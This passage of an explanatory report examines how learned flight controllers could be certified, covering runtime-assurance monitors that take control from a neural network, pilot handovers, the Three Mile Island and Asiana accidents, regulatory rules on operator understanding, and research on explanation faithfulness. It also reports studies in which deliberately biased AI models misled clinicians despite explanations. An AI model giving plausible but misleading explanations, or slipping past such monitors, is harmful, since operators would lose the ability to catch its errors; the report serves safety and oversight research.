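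"100% correct" outputs means that the outputs agree with the table at the listed points, so the safety net will preserve any bad advice in the table. The horizontal table has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, which would put them 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that is a gap of about 3,100 feet. An earlier version of the method verified whole regions between the points, but only for a single time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. The new horizontal system also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and the full specifications behind the two systems are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified tables.

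Within those limits, this is probably the cleanest solution, since it requires no predictions in flight. But it works only for networks that compress a finite table, which rules out the altitude controller.

### When no backup can help

ASTM describes a scenario in which the monitor triggers and the recovery function takes over, but the aircraft still crosses the outer boundary. This can happen during landing. With the same backup as before, an aircraft 20 feet above the runway can recover only if it is sinking at less than about 12 feet per second, which is roughly the normal rate of descent on approach. A monitor set to keep the aircraft recoverable at all times would therefore take over on almost every landing, while one set to trigger later would act too late. A backup that pulls up harder would add some margin but could cause a stall or tail strike. This is one reason why adding runtime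 assurance is not always enough to meet level A for a controller that flies down to the runway.

A suitable monitor is not always available. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway after touchdown. Networks use images from three cameras to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to it, and an autopilot steers accordingly. A limit on steering would not catch a plausible estimate that is wrong by 10 metres. To catch it, a monitor would need its own way to locate the centre line, and if that were accurate and trusted enough, the designers might not need the networks. According to AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, it is an open research question under which conditions a Simplex architecture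 cannot work.

### Misleading sensors and needless takeovers

ASTM's input manager uses range checks to reject impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and consistency checks to compare independent measurements using a model of how they should be related. If the altimeter is stuck while another sensor shows the aircraft sinking at 20 feet per second, the altimeter reading will be 100 feet higher than expected after five seconds. But a conventional altimeter and climb-rate indicator both measure outside air pressure, often through the same port. If ice blocks that port, the altitude reading stops changing and the climb rate reads zero, so the two readings are consistent even as the aircraft descends. This is another common-cause failure, and only a measurement that doesn't depend on the port, such as satellite navigation, will reveal it.

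The monitor must also avoid false alarms. If it makes ten checks a second and wrongly triggers once in a million checks, it will take control needlessly about every 28 hours. Requiring three bad checks in a row would remove most isolated glitches. It would also delay a needed takeover by two checks, during which an aircraft sinking at 50 feet per second loses only about 10 feet. The rule would not prevent a needless takeover caused by a faulty reading that lasts several seconds.

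If the network regains control just inside the threshold and immediately repeats its error, the system may alternate between the two controllers, which ASTM calls chattering. Designers usually prevent this by setting a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away, such as waiting until the aircraft is within 100 feet of its target altitude. ASTM also requires them to prevent harmful jolts when control switches. If the network is commanding 3 degrees nose-down and the backup 5 degrees nose-up, the system has to shift gradually from one command to the other, and the monitor's prediction should include the time this takes.

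### Handing control to a person

The ASTM standard allows a human to act as the recovery function. This is the oldest form of backup, and many proposals for learned controllers rely on it. But it fits poorly with the rest of the standard, under which a recovery function should be available when selected and should keep the aircraft within bounds. In its ground-collision example, the standard treats the pilot as the unassured component, because a licence does not fully account for the ways people fail.

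The pilot's response time can be enough to rule the arrangement out. In the altitude example, the automatic backup took over within a second. Suppose a pilot busy with another task needs eight seconds to notice the alert, work out what is happening and pull back. At a sink rate of 50 feet per second, the aircraft loses 400 feet before the pilot acts and another 156 while levelling off. The total of 556 feet exceeds the 500-foot allowance, even if the pilot does everything right after the delay. At 20 feet per second, the total is 185 feet, so the handover works.

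The X-62A's safety pilots were in a much better position because watching the agents was their job and they knew they might have to intervene at any moment. An airline pilot three hours into a cruise may not know that the monitor has been trimming the network's commands for the last ten minutes, or that ice is the reason. If the monitor then disconnects everything and sounds a warning, the pilot takes over an aircraft that is already near its limits and has to work out its state before choosing what to do. An estimate of eight seconds, or any other figure, therefore depends on what the pilot knows beforehand, and the manufacturer has to support it with evidence about people.

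## What rules require operators to understand

Aviation, nuclear and medical regulators all have rules meant to give operators the knowledge of system state they need in a handover. Two accidents show what can happen when operators lack that knowledge.

### A misleading light and a misunderstood mode

Early on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling water rose, a relief valve opened, and the protection system tripped the reactor. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The plant had installed the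 light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

The leak lasted about two hours and 22 minutes, according to BTW Media. Other instruments showed signs of it, such as falling pressure and a hot drain pipe. But the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure. The operators' training had stressed that this tank must never fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. In fact the reactor was losing water, and much of the core melted. The President's Commission concluded that mistakes by poorly trained staff had turned what should have been a minor incident into a major accident.

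On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot selected an autopilot mode that he expected to help the aircraft descend, but the autopilot began a climb towards an altitude the crew had set earlier. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, pulling the levers back switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts thrust to hold a chosen speed, to a state called HOLD, in which it does not move the levers. The pilot believed it would still add thrust if the aircraft became too slow. The Boeing 777 slowed to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, and struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

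The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of speed. It said that the complexity of the automation, and how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described it, also contributed.

At Three Mile Island, an indicator light misled the operators. An inspector could have found that problem by tracing the light's wiring, without testing any operators. On the Asiana flight, the cockpit display correctly showed HOLD, but the pilot was wrong about what HOLD would do. An inspector would have had to question pilots or watch them fly a similar approach to find that problem. It therefore matters whether a rule requires testing the display, the system's explanation, the operator's performance of a task or the operator's knowledge.

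### Flight decks

The main rule for the flight decks of large aircraft is section 25.1302, which is nearly the same in the European and American regulations. EASA adopted it in 2007 and the FAA in 2013, so it did not apply when the 777 was certified in 1995. It has four parts:

- The crew must have the controls and information they need for their tasks.
- The controls and information must be clear and accessible, and must make the crew aware of the effects of their actions where safety depends on it.
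- The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" where it matters to the crew, and must allow them to intervene.
- The equipment must, as far as practicable, help the crew manage the errors that one can reasonably expect them to make.

Manufacturers usually combine several kinds of evidence. They can compare the design with an already approved one, describe how it works, or calculate whether both pilots can see a display. They can also have pilots try the equipment in a mock-up, a simulator or the aircraft itself. The authorities expect more trials for novel or complex equipment, but set no general number of pilots or pass mark. EASA notes that the guidance, much like the FAA's circular on system safety, treats the probability of crew error as impossible to predict.

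"Predictable" is the requirement that a learned controller has difficulty meeting. Under the guidance, a system is predictable if trained pilots can remember enough about it to know what it will do in foreseeable circumstances. The hand-written altitude law meets this definition, but no pilot can memorise a network's 4,481 numbers.

A manufacturer might address this problem by giving pilots a simpler statement that is true of the network. If engineers can prove that the controller always disconnects before the airspeed falls below 220 knots, pilots can rely on that limit without knowing how the network chooses each command. The manufacturer would still have to show that pilots remember the limit and that it gives them enough information to act.

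EASA considers section 25.1302 a valid starting point for AI that assists pilots. EASA has no equivalent for air traffic control, where the EU regulation requires a safety assessment of changes but sets no human factors requirements for equipment design.

### Nuclear control rooms

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required control rooms to show directly whether relief valves are open or closed. An inspector can verify this by checking the sensor and its wiring. Another requirement, that control rooms reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles, is much harder to verify.

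NRC staff use a guide, NUREG-0711, to review how applicants meet this requirement. It covers everything from the analysis of operators' tasks to training and monitoring after the plant opens. Much of the review concerns the designers' work. For example, the applicant has to compare the displays with the list of tasks and show that they provide the information needed for each task.

The most demanding step is integrated system validation. Crews of trained operators who did not design the control room respond to realistic events in a full simulator, including events with failed instruments. Observers record the plant's condition and the crew's actions, workload and situation awareness. They can assess situation awareness by questioning the crew. The applicant sets the criteria beforehand and states which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to diagnose problems. If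 the design fails a deciding measure, the applicant must resolve the problem before the NRC can accept the design.

Suppose the test event is a relief valve that sticks open while its indicator wrongly shows it closed. The applicant might require the crew to close the backup valve within ten minutes and keep the core covered with water. If situation awareness is only a diagnostic measure, a crew could pass by following the emergency procedure without realising the indicator was wrong.

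Such a pass is less worrying than it sounds, because after 1979 the industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first diagnosing the cause. The change was partly meant to depend less on operators' understanding, which makes sense for events that the procedure writers can foresee. For a learned feedwater controller, the writers would have to know what its errors look like from the control room. If they don't, operators need to understand the controller well enough to recognize its errors themselves.

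### Medical devices

IEC 62366 is the international standard for medical device usability. Under it, manufacturers identify who will use the device, what mistakes those users could make, and which mistakes could cause harm. They improve the design through small trials, then run a final evaluation on the hazardous situations they selected. The standard covers the whole user interface, including labels and instructions.

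In its 2016 human factors guidance, the FDA recommends that the final evaluation include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. An insulin controller operated by adult patients or by the parents of young patients might therefore need 15 of each, plus 15 older children if they use it themselves. Participants should represent real users, not the manufacturer's employees, and should receive only the training real users would get. They perform the critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm, in realistic simulated conditions.

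The FDA also expects manufacturers to test knowledge where they cannot watch someone perform a task. For an insulin pump that has lost its sensor signal, a tester could ask, "Is the pump still giving you insulin, and if so, how much?" The answer would reveal whether a participant who pressed all the right buttons after the alarm wrongly believes that delivery has stopped. Someone with that belief could inject extra insulin.

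The recommendation of 15 participants is based on research about finding faults in designs. The FDA cites an experiment by Laura Faulkner in which 60 people used timesheet software. Random groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and no group found fewer than 90%. This is good evidence that 15 people will expose most of the common problems in a design, though a medical device may have different problems from timesheet software.

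A test with 15 participants is weak evidence that users rarely make a particular mistake. If all 15 answer the insulin question correctly, the 95% upper bound on the share of users who would get it wrong is about 18%. A misunderstanding shared by one user in 50 has a 74% chance of not appearing in the test. The FDA doesn't treat 15 correct answers as a measured success rate. Manufacturers investigate why each mistake occurred and argue about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One participant who misreads the dose could therefore count against the device more than five who are slow to find a menu.

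### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule that operators must understand an AI system. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers (the people or organisations that use a system under their own authority) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also include information that helps explain the output.

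Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to detect anomalies. The provider must also enable them to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override or stop the system.

Both articles require providers to "enable" understanding, but an overseer could still misunderstand a system that has clear instructions and a good display. Neither article requires a test of what overseers understand, though a provider could use one as evidence. When a system is used in a hospital, the deployer will usually be the hospital itself, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The clinician who has to interpret the output has few direct rights or duties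 under the Act.

The articles also cover a system's general abilities more than its state at a particular moment. A clinician might know that a dosing network is less accurate during exercise without knowing that the patient has just started exercising. The duty to enable monitoring and anomaly detection partly fills this gap, but the Act does not define how much an overseer should know or how soon.

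Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for the sensitive uses listed in the Act. These include safety components in the supply of electricity, so they could cover some nuclear applications. The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

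Articles 13 and 14 of the Act apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires future aviation rules to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 partly for this purpose. Its rulemaking plan also lists the regulations on licensing pilots and air traffic controllers among those concerned, so some of the requirements could end up in training rules instead of design rules.

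### EASA's objectives for explanations

EASA has gone further than the Act in describing what an operator should receive. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper separates the technical explanations that engineers and investigators need from "operational explainability", which is for the person using the system. The agency admits that explainability has to be "operationalised", or turned into things an assessor can check, before anyone can measure or assess it. It proposes five attributes.

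The developer first decides which outputs need an explanation (objective EXP-10). The next seven objectives cover the attributes, shown here with possible applications to the altitude controller in ice.

| Attribute | What the developer should do | Altitude controller in ice |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability (EXP-11) | Present the explanation clearly and unambiguously | Show "nose 7° up to hold height", not the network's internal values |
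| Relevance (EXP-12) | Give the pilot what is needed to judge whether the action is appropriate | Include the falling airspeed |
| Level of abstraction (EXP-13, EXP-14) | Suit the detail to the task, the situation and the user, who should be able to adjust it where the system allows | Show one line when the pilot is busy and more in calm cruise |
| Timeliness (EXP-15, EXP-16) | Decide when the explanation appears, and offer more on request | Warn the pilot well before the 10-degree limit |
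| Validity (EXP-17) | Ensure that the explanation is valid | Blame the altitude error only if it really caused the command |

Two more objectives concern the monitors described in the previous section. Pilots should have training and procedures for the monitors' alerts (EXP-18), and should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them (EXP-19).

The attributes are useful because an explanation can have some and lack others. In the iced aircraft, the explanation "nose raised because altitude was below target" may be clear, timely and true, but it lacks relevance because it leaves out the speed.

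They are much less useful as a test. EASA suggests ways to comply with the objectives for the first four attributes, but these mostly describe a good explanation. For relevance, the objective is that the user can use the explanation to judge whether a decision is appropriate, and the suggested means of compliance defines a relevant explanation as one that lets the user do this. EASA also lists possible contents, such as the system's goal, the sources it used and the weight it gave to each factor, but gives no method for finding out whether the user's judgement improves. For validity, which is probably the hardest attribute to check in a neural network, EASA suggests no means of compliance.

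Some of the attributes also conflict. A detailed explanation helps the pilot understand but takes time to read, while a short one may leave out a fact the pilot needs. EASA recognises this trade-off but leaves developers to resolve it. It accepts that an explanation during a time-critical event may not help and can come afterwards. It also counts what pilots learn in training as "latent explainability", since they can use it to work out why the system is acting as it is. Latent explainability would have helped the Asiana pilot most, but it is hard to provide for a network whose behaviour can't be summarised in a short rule.

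Explanation is only part of understanding a system's state. *A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Bernard, Perello-March and colleagues, 2024) separates explanation from transparency, which covers what the system is doing now and will do next. The National Academies report makes a similar distinction. In the iced aircraft, transparency is more useful, because the pilot mainly needs to know how close the controller is to its pitch limit. EASA covers this elsewhere, in its objectives for systems that work in a team with people. These systems should be able to reinforce the user's situation awareness (HF-02) and support awareness shared between the user and the system (HF-03), but EASA again does not say how much awareness is enough.

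### More authority, different explanations

EASA divides its three AI levels into sublevels, and the need for an explanation depends on what the system may do on its own.

At Level 1A, the system only helps the user perceive more clearly, for example by highlighting nearby traffic, and the existing rules are enough. At Level 1B, it supports a decision, so the user needs an explanation to judge its advice. Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude function probably belongs here. At Level 2A, the system carries out assigned tasks while the user supervises, as with the learned altitude controller. EASA expects a system at this level to report on its decisions and actions. At Level 2B, the system and the user share a goal and may negotiate, which requires the most communication.

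At Level 3A, the user doesn't watch continuously but can override the system when necessary. The explanation therefore has to give someone who may know almost nothing about the current situation enough information to make a decision. At Level 3B there is no user, so nobody needs an operational explanation.

A developer can thus remove the requirement by removing the operator. This is consistent, but the safety case then rests entirely on evidence about the machine. Such systems are unlikely to be approved soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, or at Level 3B before 2050. If so, even the altitude controller is years from approval, and explanations of advice at Level 1B matter most for now.

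### What the newer proposals change

NPA 2025-07 turns much of this guidance into proposed specifications for Levels 1 and 2. EASA told Halldale that explainability and human-centred design are meant to ensure operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely.

Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, link the agency's earlier ethics objectives to Articles 13 and 14. They also show that the agency has moved over-reliance from ethics to human factors, and some questions about interacting with AI to explainability. This seems sensible, because a simulator trial can show whether pilots follow bad advice, which is harder to establish through an ethics review.

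*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that the draft still separates operational from technical explanations and introduces two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the monitoring in place of a person. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

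Delegated oversight requires a loose reading of the Article, which calls for oversight by "natural persons". This approach resembles the independent monitors used in runtime assurance, and may be safer than asking a bored person to watch a screen. But a monitor cannot meet a requirement for human understanding, so EASA would have to explain which people still oversee the system and what they need to know.

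In September 2026, EASA advised other authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, but it did not propose a measure of understanding that reviewers could use to answer that question.

### Which problems the rules would catch

The table uses the two accidents to roughly compare the rules. The middle column shows what each rule mainly tests. The last two columns give estimates of whether an assessor who applied the rule carefully would notice a light that shows only the command, or a crew that misunderstands a mode.

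| Rule or guidance | Mainly tests | Misleading light | Misunderstood mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 25.1302 | Display and equipment behaviour, with task performance in pilot trials | Yes | Only if the trials include the right situation |
| NUREG-0711 | Display during design checks, then crews' task performance | Yes | Only if a simulated event depends on the mode |
| IEC 62366 and FDA guidance | Task performance, and knowledge where needed | Yes, if a user could act on it dangerously | Yes, if the manufacturer thinks to ask |
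| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions and the clarity of outputs | Probably | Only if it stems from poor instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the design enables people to understand and intervene | Probably | Uncertain, because no test of people is required |
| EASA's EXP-10 to EXP-19 | The explanation, plus training for monitor alerts | Yes, through validity | Uncertain, because the objectives include no test of belief |

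All of them deal fairly well with the light, since an engineer can identify the false impression it gives. The misunderstood mode is harder because someone has to suspect the mistake before designing a question or scenario to reveal it. With a conventional autothrottle, a specialist can read the logic and pick out the modes that might surprise a pilot. A learned controller has no list of modes to check. Verification tools could help make one by searching for conditions in which the network's response differs sharply from what a pilot would expect, but someone would first have to find out what pilots expect.

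### The pilots' objection to black boxes

Pilots' organisations want a stricter standard. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out their joint position in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, published in December 2025. They consider a system unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if it is a "black box", meaning that nobody can understand or trace its inputs, processing and decisions. They say AI should offer pilots options instead of a fixed outcome, show how it selected them and how confident it is, and leave the decision to the pilot. They also say pilots must be able to override any automation that acts on the AI's output.

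The organisations' best argument is that if pilots remain accountable for the outcome, they need a matching degree of control and understanding. The organisations also want pilots to trust a system only as far as its abilities justify, based on an accurate understanding of how it works and where it fails. They reject attempts to promote trust for its own sake. This position fits the evidence that explanations can increase trust without giving people useful information.

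Their standard is harder to defend as a condition for every system, because pilots can't trace the code in a conventional autopilot either. They rely on training that describes its behaviour, and on engineers and regulators who can trace the code. The stronger objection to a neural network is that engineers can't trace it to requirements, and a better cockpit display would not change that. Even if engineers could trace it, the pilot might still misunderstand it, as the Asiana pilot misunderstood a conventional autothrottle.

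Offering options is also less useful when the crew has no time to compare them, which is why existing collision-avoidance systems give a single instruction to climb or descend. ECA and IFALPA want regulators to hold AI to the same standard as other aircraft systems, but banning AI from giving single instructions would hold it to a different one. Offering options makes much more sense for choosing a cruise altitude, when the pilot has minutes to decide.

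The organisations also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a person saw at any time. Similarly, EASA's objective EXP-09 says that recordings should let investigators reconstruct the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with the user. After an accident, such a recording could prove that HOLD was on the display, but not what the pilot thought HOLD meant. Investigators of the Asiana crash learned that by interviewing the pilot.

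## Why the quality of explanations is hard to measure

EASA suggests no way to show that an explanation is valid, and researchers have not agreed on one. One difficulty is that "good explanation" can mean several things. An explanation may be faithful, meaning it reflects what actually determined the output, it may be convincing, or it may help someone make a better decision. The iced aircraft example shows how an explanation can have some of these qualities but not others (the entries for "convincing" are guesses).

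| Explanation shown to the pilot | Faithful? | Convincing? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nose raised because altitude was below target" | Yes | Yes | No, it leaves out the speed |
| The network's 4,481 numbers | Yes | No | No |
| "Nose raised to avoid traffic below" | No, the network has no input for traffic | Yes | No |
| "Nose raised because of ice on the wings" | No, the network has no input for ice | Yes | Yes |

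The last row is a difficult case for any rule that requires validity, because a strictly faithful account of the network's command can't include ice, the underlying problem.

### Attribution for a single command

Feature attribution, a common way to explain a network's output, gives each input a score for its part in that output. The hand-written altitude law is a good test case because its workings are known. If the aircraft is 200 feet low and climbing at 20 feet per second, the law commands 0.02 × 200 − 0.05 × 20 = 3 degrees. Altitude error contributes 4 degrees and climb rate contributes −1, and most methods would give those scores.

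Now suppose the aircraft is 700 feet low with the same climb rate. The formula gives 13 degrees, and the limit cuts this to 10. Four standard methods no longer agree:

| Method | What it measures | Altitude error | Climb rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the command for a small change in the input | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion | Change in the command when the input becomes zero | 11 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Each input's effect, added up while all inputs grow together from zero | 10.8 | −0.8 |
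| Shapley values | Average effect of adding the input, over every possible order | 10.5 | −0.5 |

The gradient is zero because a small change in either input leaves the command at its limit. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the actual reading x:

score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

The command is below its limit for the first 10/13 of the line, so altitude error scores 14 × 10/13, or about 10.8. But the scores depend on the baseline, which engineers have to choose. If they start from 600 feet low in level flight, the command is at its limit along the whole line and both scores are zero.

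Each of the four methods calculates a real property of the law, but the law doesn't determine which result is the reason for the 10 degrees. The altitude network has a bend like this wherever one of its 128 units switches on or off, so the methods' results have many more chances to differ.

Between those bends, the network is a simple formula and its gradient is exact. Engineers could therefore give the pilot a perfectly faithful statement, such as "the command rises by 0.021 degrees for each extra foot below target", but it might stop being true a few feet later.

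### Scoring explanations by deleting inputs

Researchers score faithfulness indirectly because there is no correct explanation to compare with. In a deletion test, they remove inputs in the explanation's order of importance, starting with the most important, and record how quickly the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, removing the top-ranked inputs should change the output a lot. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the top-ranked inputs first.

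It is hard to choose a replacement for a deleted input, since the network always needs some number for airspeed. If testers enter 0 knots, which is far outside the training data's range of 220 to 320 knots, they learn how the network responds to an aircraft that can't fly. If they enter the average, say 270 knots, the network's output doesn't change for an aircraft already flying at 270, so airspeed looks irrelevant even if the network relies on it heavily.

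Tests on images have the same problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that scores depend on how much of the image testers remove at a time, what they replace it with, and whether they track the network's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. It also describes two attempted remedies. Hooker and colleagues removed the supposedly important features and retrained the network, so that the altered images would resemble its training data. Several attribution methods then did little better than a random ranking. But the retrained network is not the one that needed explaining. A later method, ROAD, keeps the original network and fills the gaps with values meant to be realistic.

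These tests often rank methods differently. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, compares several of them and describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd attribution that can outscore leading methods on existing metrics. If a developer seeking certification can choose the metric, they can probably find one that their explanation passes.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tests metrics on cases where the correct ranking is known. It compares a perfect explanation, which is the model itself, with two randomised ones, and a sound metric should rank the perfect one first. Only SURF, the metric the paper proposes, passed, so the result needs independent confirmation. The test also shows that faithfulness alone is not enough, since a perfect explanation of the altitude network would be its 4,481 numbers, which would not help a person understand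 it.

### Networks with random weights

A simpler check is whether an explanation depends on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the highest attribution (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

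"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. One test randomised the network's weights, and the other trained the network on randomly shuffled labels. An explanation of what a network has learned should change greatly in both cases. Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without any training.

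With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The altitude law shows how this can happen when a method multiplies the gradient by the input. Suppose random weights of −0.03 and 0.04 replace 0.02 and −0.05. For the aircraft that is 200 feet low and climbing at 20 feet per second, the scores change from 4 and −1 to −6 and 0.8. Both signs flip, but altitude error still ranks first because 200 is much larger than 20.

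Newer methods can have the same fault. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that maps from the SplitLRP method kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. But the check is not standardised. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and uses 32 images, so its results are hard to compare with the others. *Hidden Monotonicity* also acknowledges published criticism of randomising from the output end.

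The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the sanity check a necessary condition. A map that passes depends on the model's weights but may still describe them wrongly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report a sanity check, at least one measure of faithfulness, at least one measure of stability, and any known weaknesses, such as inputs that vary together. A certification file could reasonably include all of these, but a regulator would still have to decide what scores are good enough.

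### When people can see the whole model

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided the faithfulness problem by using a model simple enough to display in full. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. Some saw the formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The formula had a two-feature version and an eight-feature version, which almost always made the same predictions.

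In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Following the model would have made everyone more accurate on ordinary apartments. The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who could not.

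The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula did not appear. In the fourth, it reappeared but essentially vanished for people who were warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers think the details of the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

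A warning that the readings no longer fit their usual pattern might therefore help the pilot of an iced aircraft more than a display of the controller's reasons. EASA already wants developers to monitor inputs in this way. Pilots know far more about flying than most people know about apartment prices, so the effect may not be the same size for them, but too much information on a display is a familiar problem in cockpits too.

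### Wrong advice with an explanation

Many studies that favour explanations have a design flaw. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviews several in which explanations improved people's decisions but the AI alone did better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people helped by the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. When the AI is more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to agree with it will look helpful, including a bad explanation.

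Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge beer and book reviews and answer law school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. In none of the three tasks did adding explanations, even ones written by an expert, make people significantly more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

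On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the average doesn't show. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes there.

Overall accuracy can hide an increase in missed errors, especially when a controller is rarely wrong. Suppose a controller gives the right command in 999 situations out of 1,000. Without explanations, operators accept 95% of the right commands and catch 80% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 97% of the right commands but catch only 40% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rises from 95.0% to 96.9%, while the share of errors they miss triples. A study has to include enough wrong commands and report performance on them separately, or its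 results could favor an explanation that makes the system more dangerous.

Some studies with positive results include no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed clinicians only cases in which the AI was correct, and described this as a limitation.

### What people prefer and what helps them

Asking users which explanation they like is much easier than testing their decisions. Another shortcut is to ask them to predict the AI's answer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both shortcuts with a test of users' actual decisions.

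The study used 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that was right three times out of four. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the prediction task, 183 people guessed what the AI would decide about each meal's fat content. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, most with the AI's advice and explanations.

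| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred in the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred in the real task | 37% | 63% |
| Correct in the real task when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct in the real task when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred one explanation in the prediction task and the other in the real task, where the one they preferred left them worse at catching mistakes. A manufacturer that relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore have picked the wrong design. The results of the prediction task would not have exposed the problem, because people did equally well in it with either explanation.

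This experiment also provides some evidence for explanations. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who had only the advice and 46% for those without AI. The last two groups had just 19 and 18 people, but Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

More recent work shows a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations and spent time looking at them, but accepted about as many recommendations as before and were no more confident in their decisions. The study suggests that they treated the explanation as reassurance rather than as evidence to check.

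### Clinicians with a biased model

Professionals might do better than online participants because they know enough to recognise a bad reason. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this by giving clinicians in 13 US states short patient cases with an AI's diagnosis. They randomly assigned some clinicians to see image-based explanations as well, and deliberately biased some of the AI models.

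Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used a standard model with explanations. With a biased model, it fell 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the biased models using irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians still made worse diagnoses, even though this information should have warned them.

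This is the strongest evidence here against treating an explanation as a safeguard, because the participants were professionals and the errors were introduced deliberately. However, results from written cases may not hold on a hospital ward, and image highlights are only one kind of explanation.

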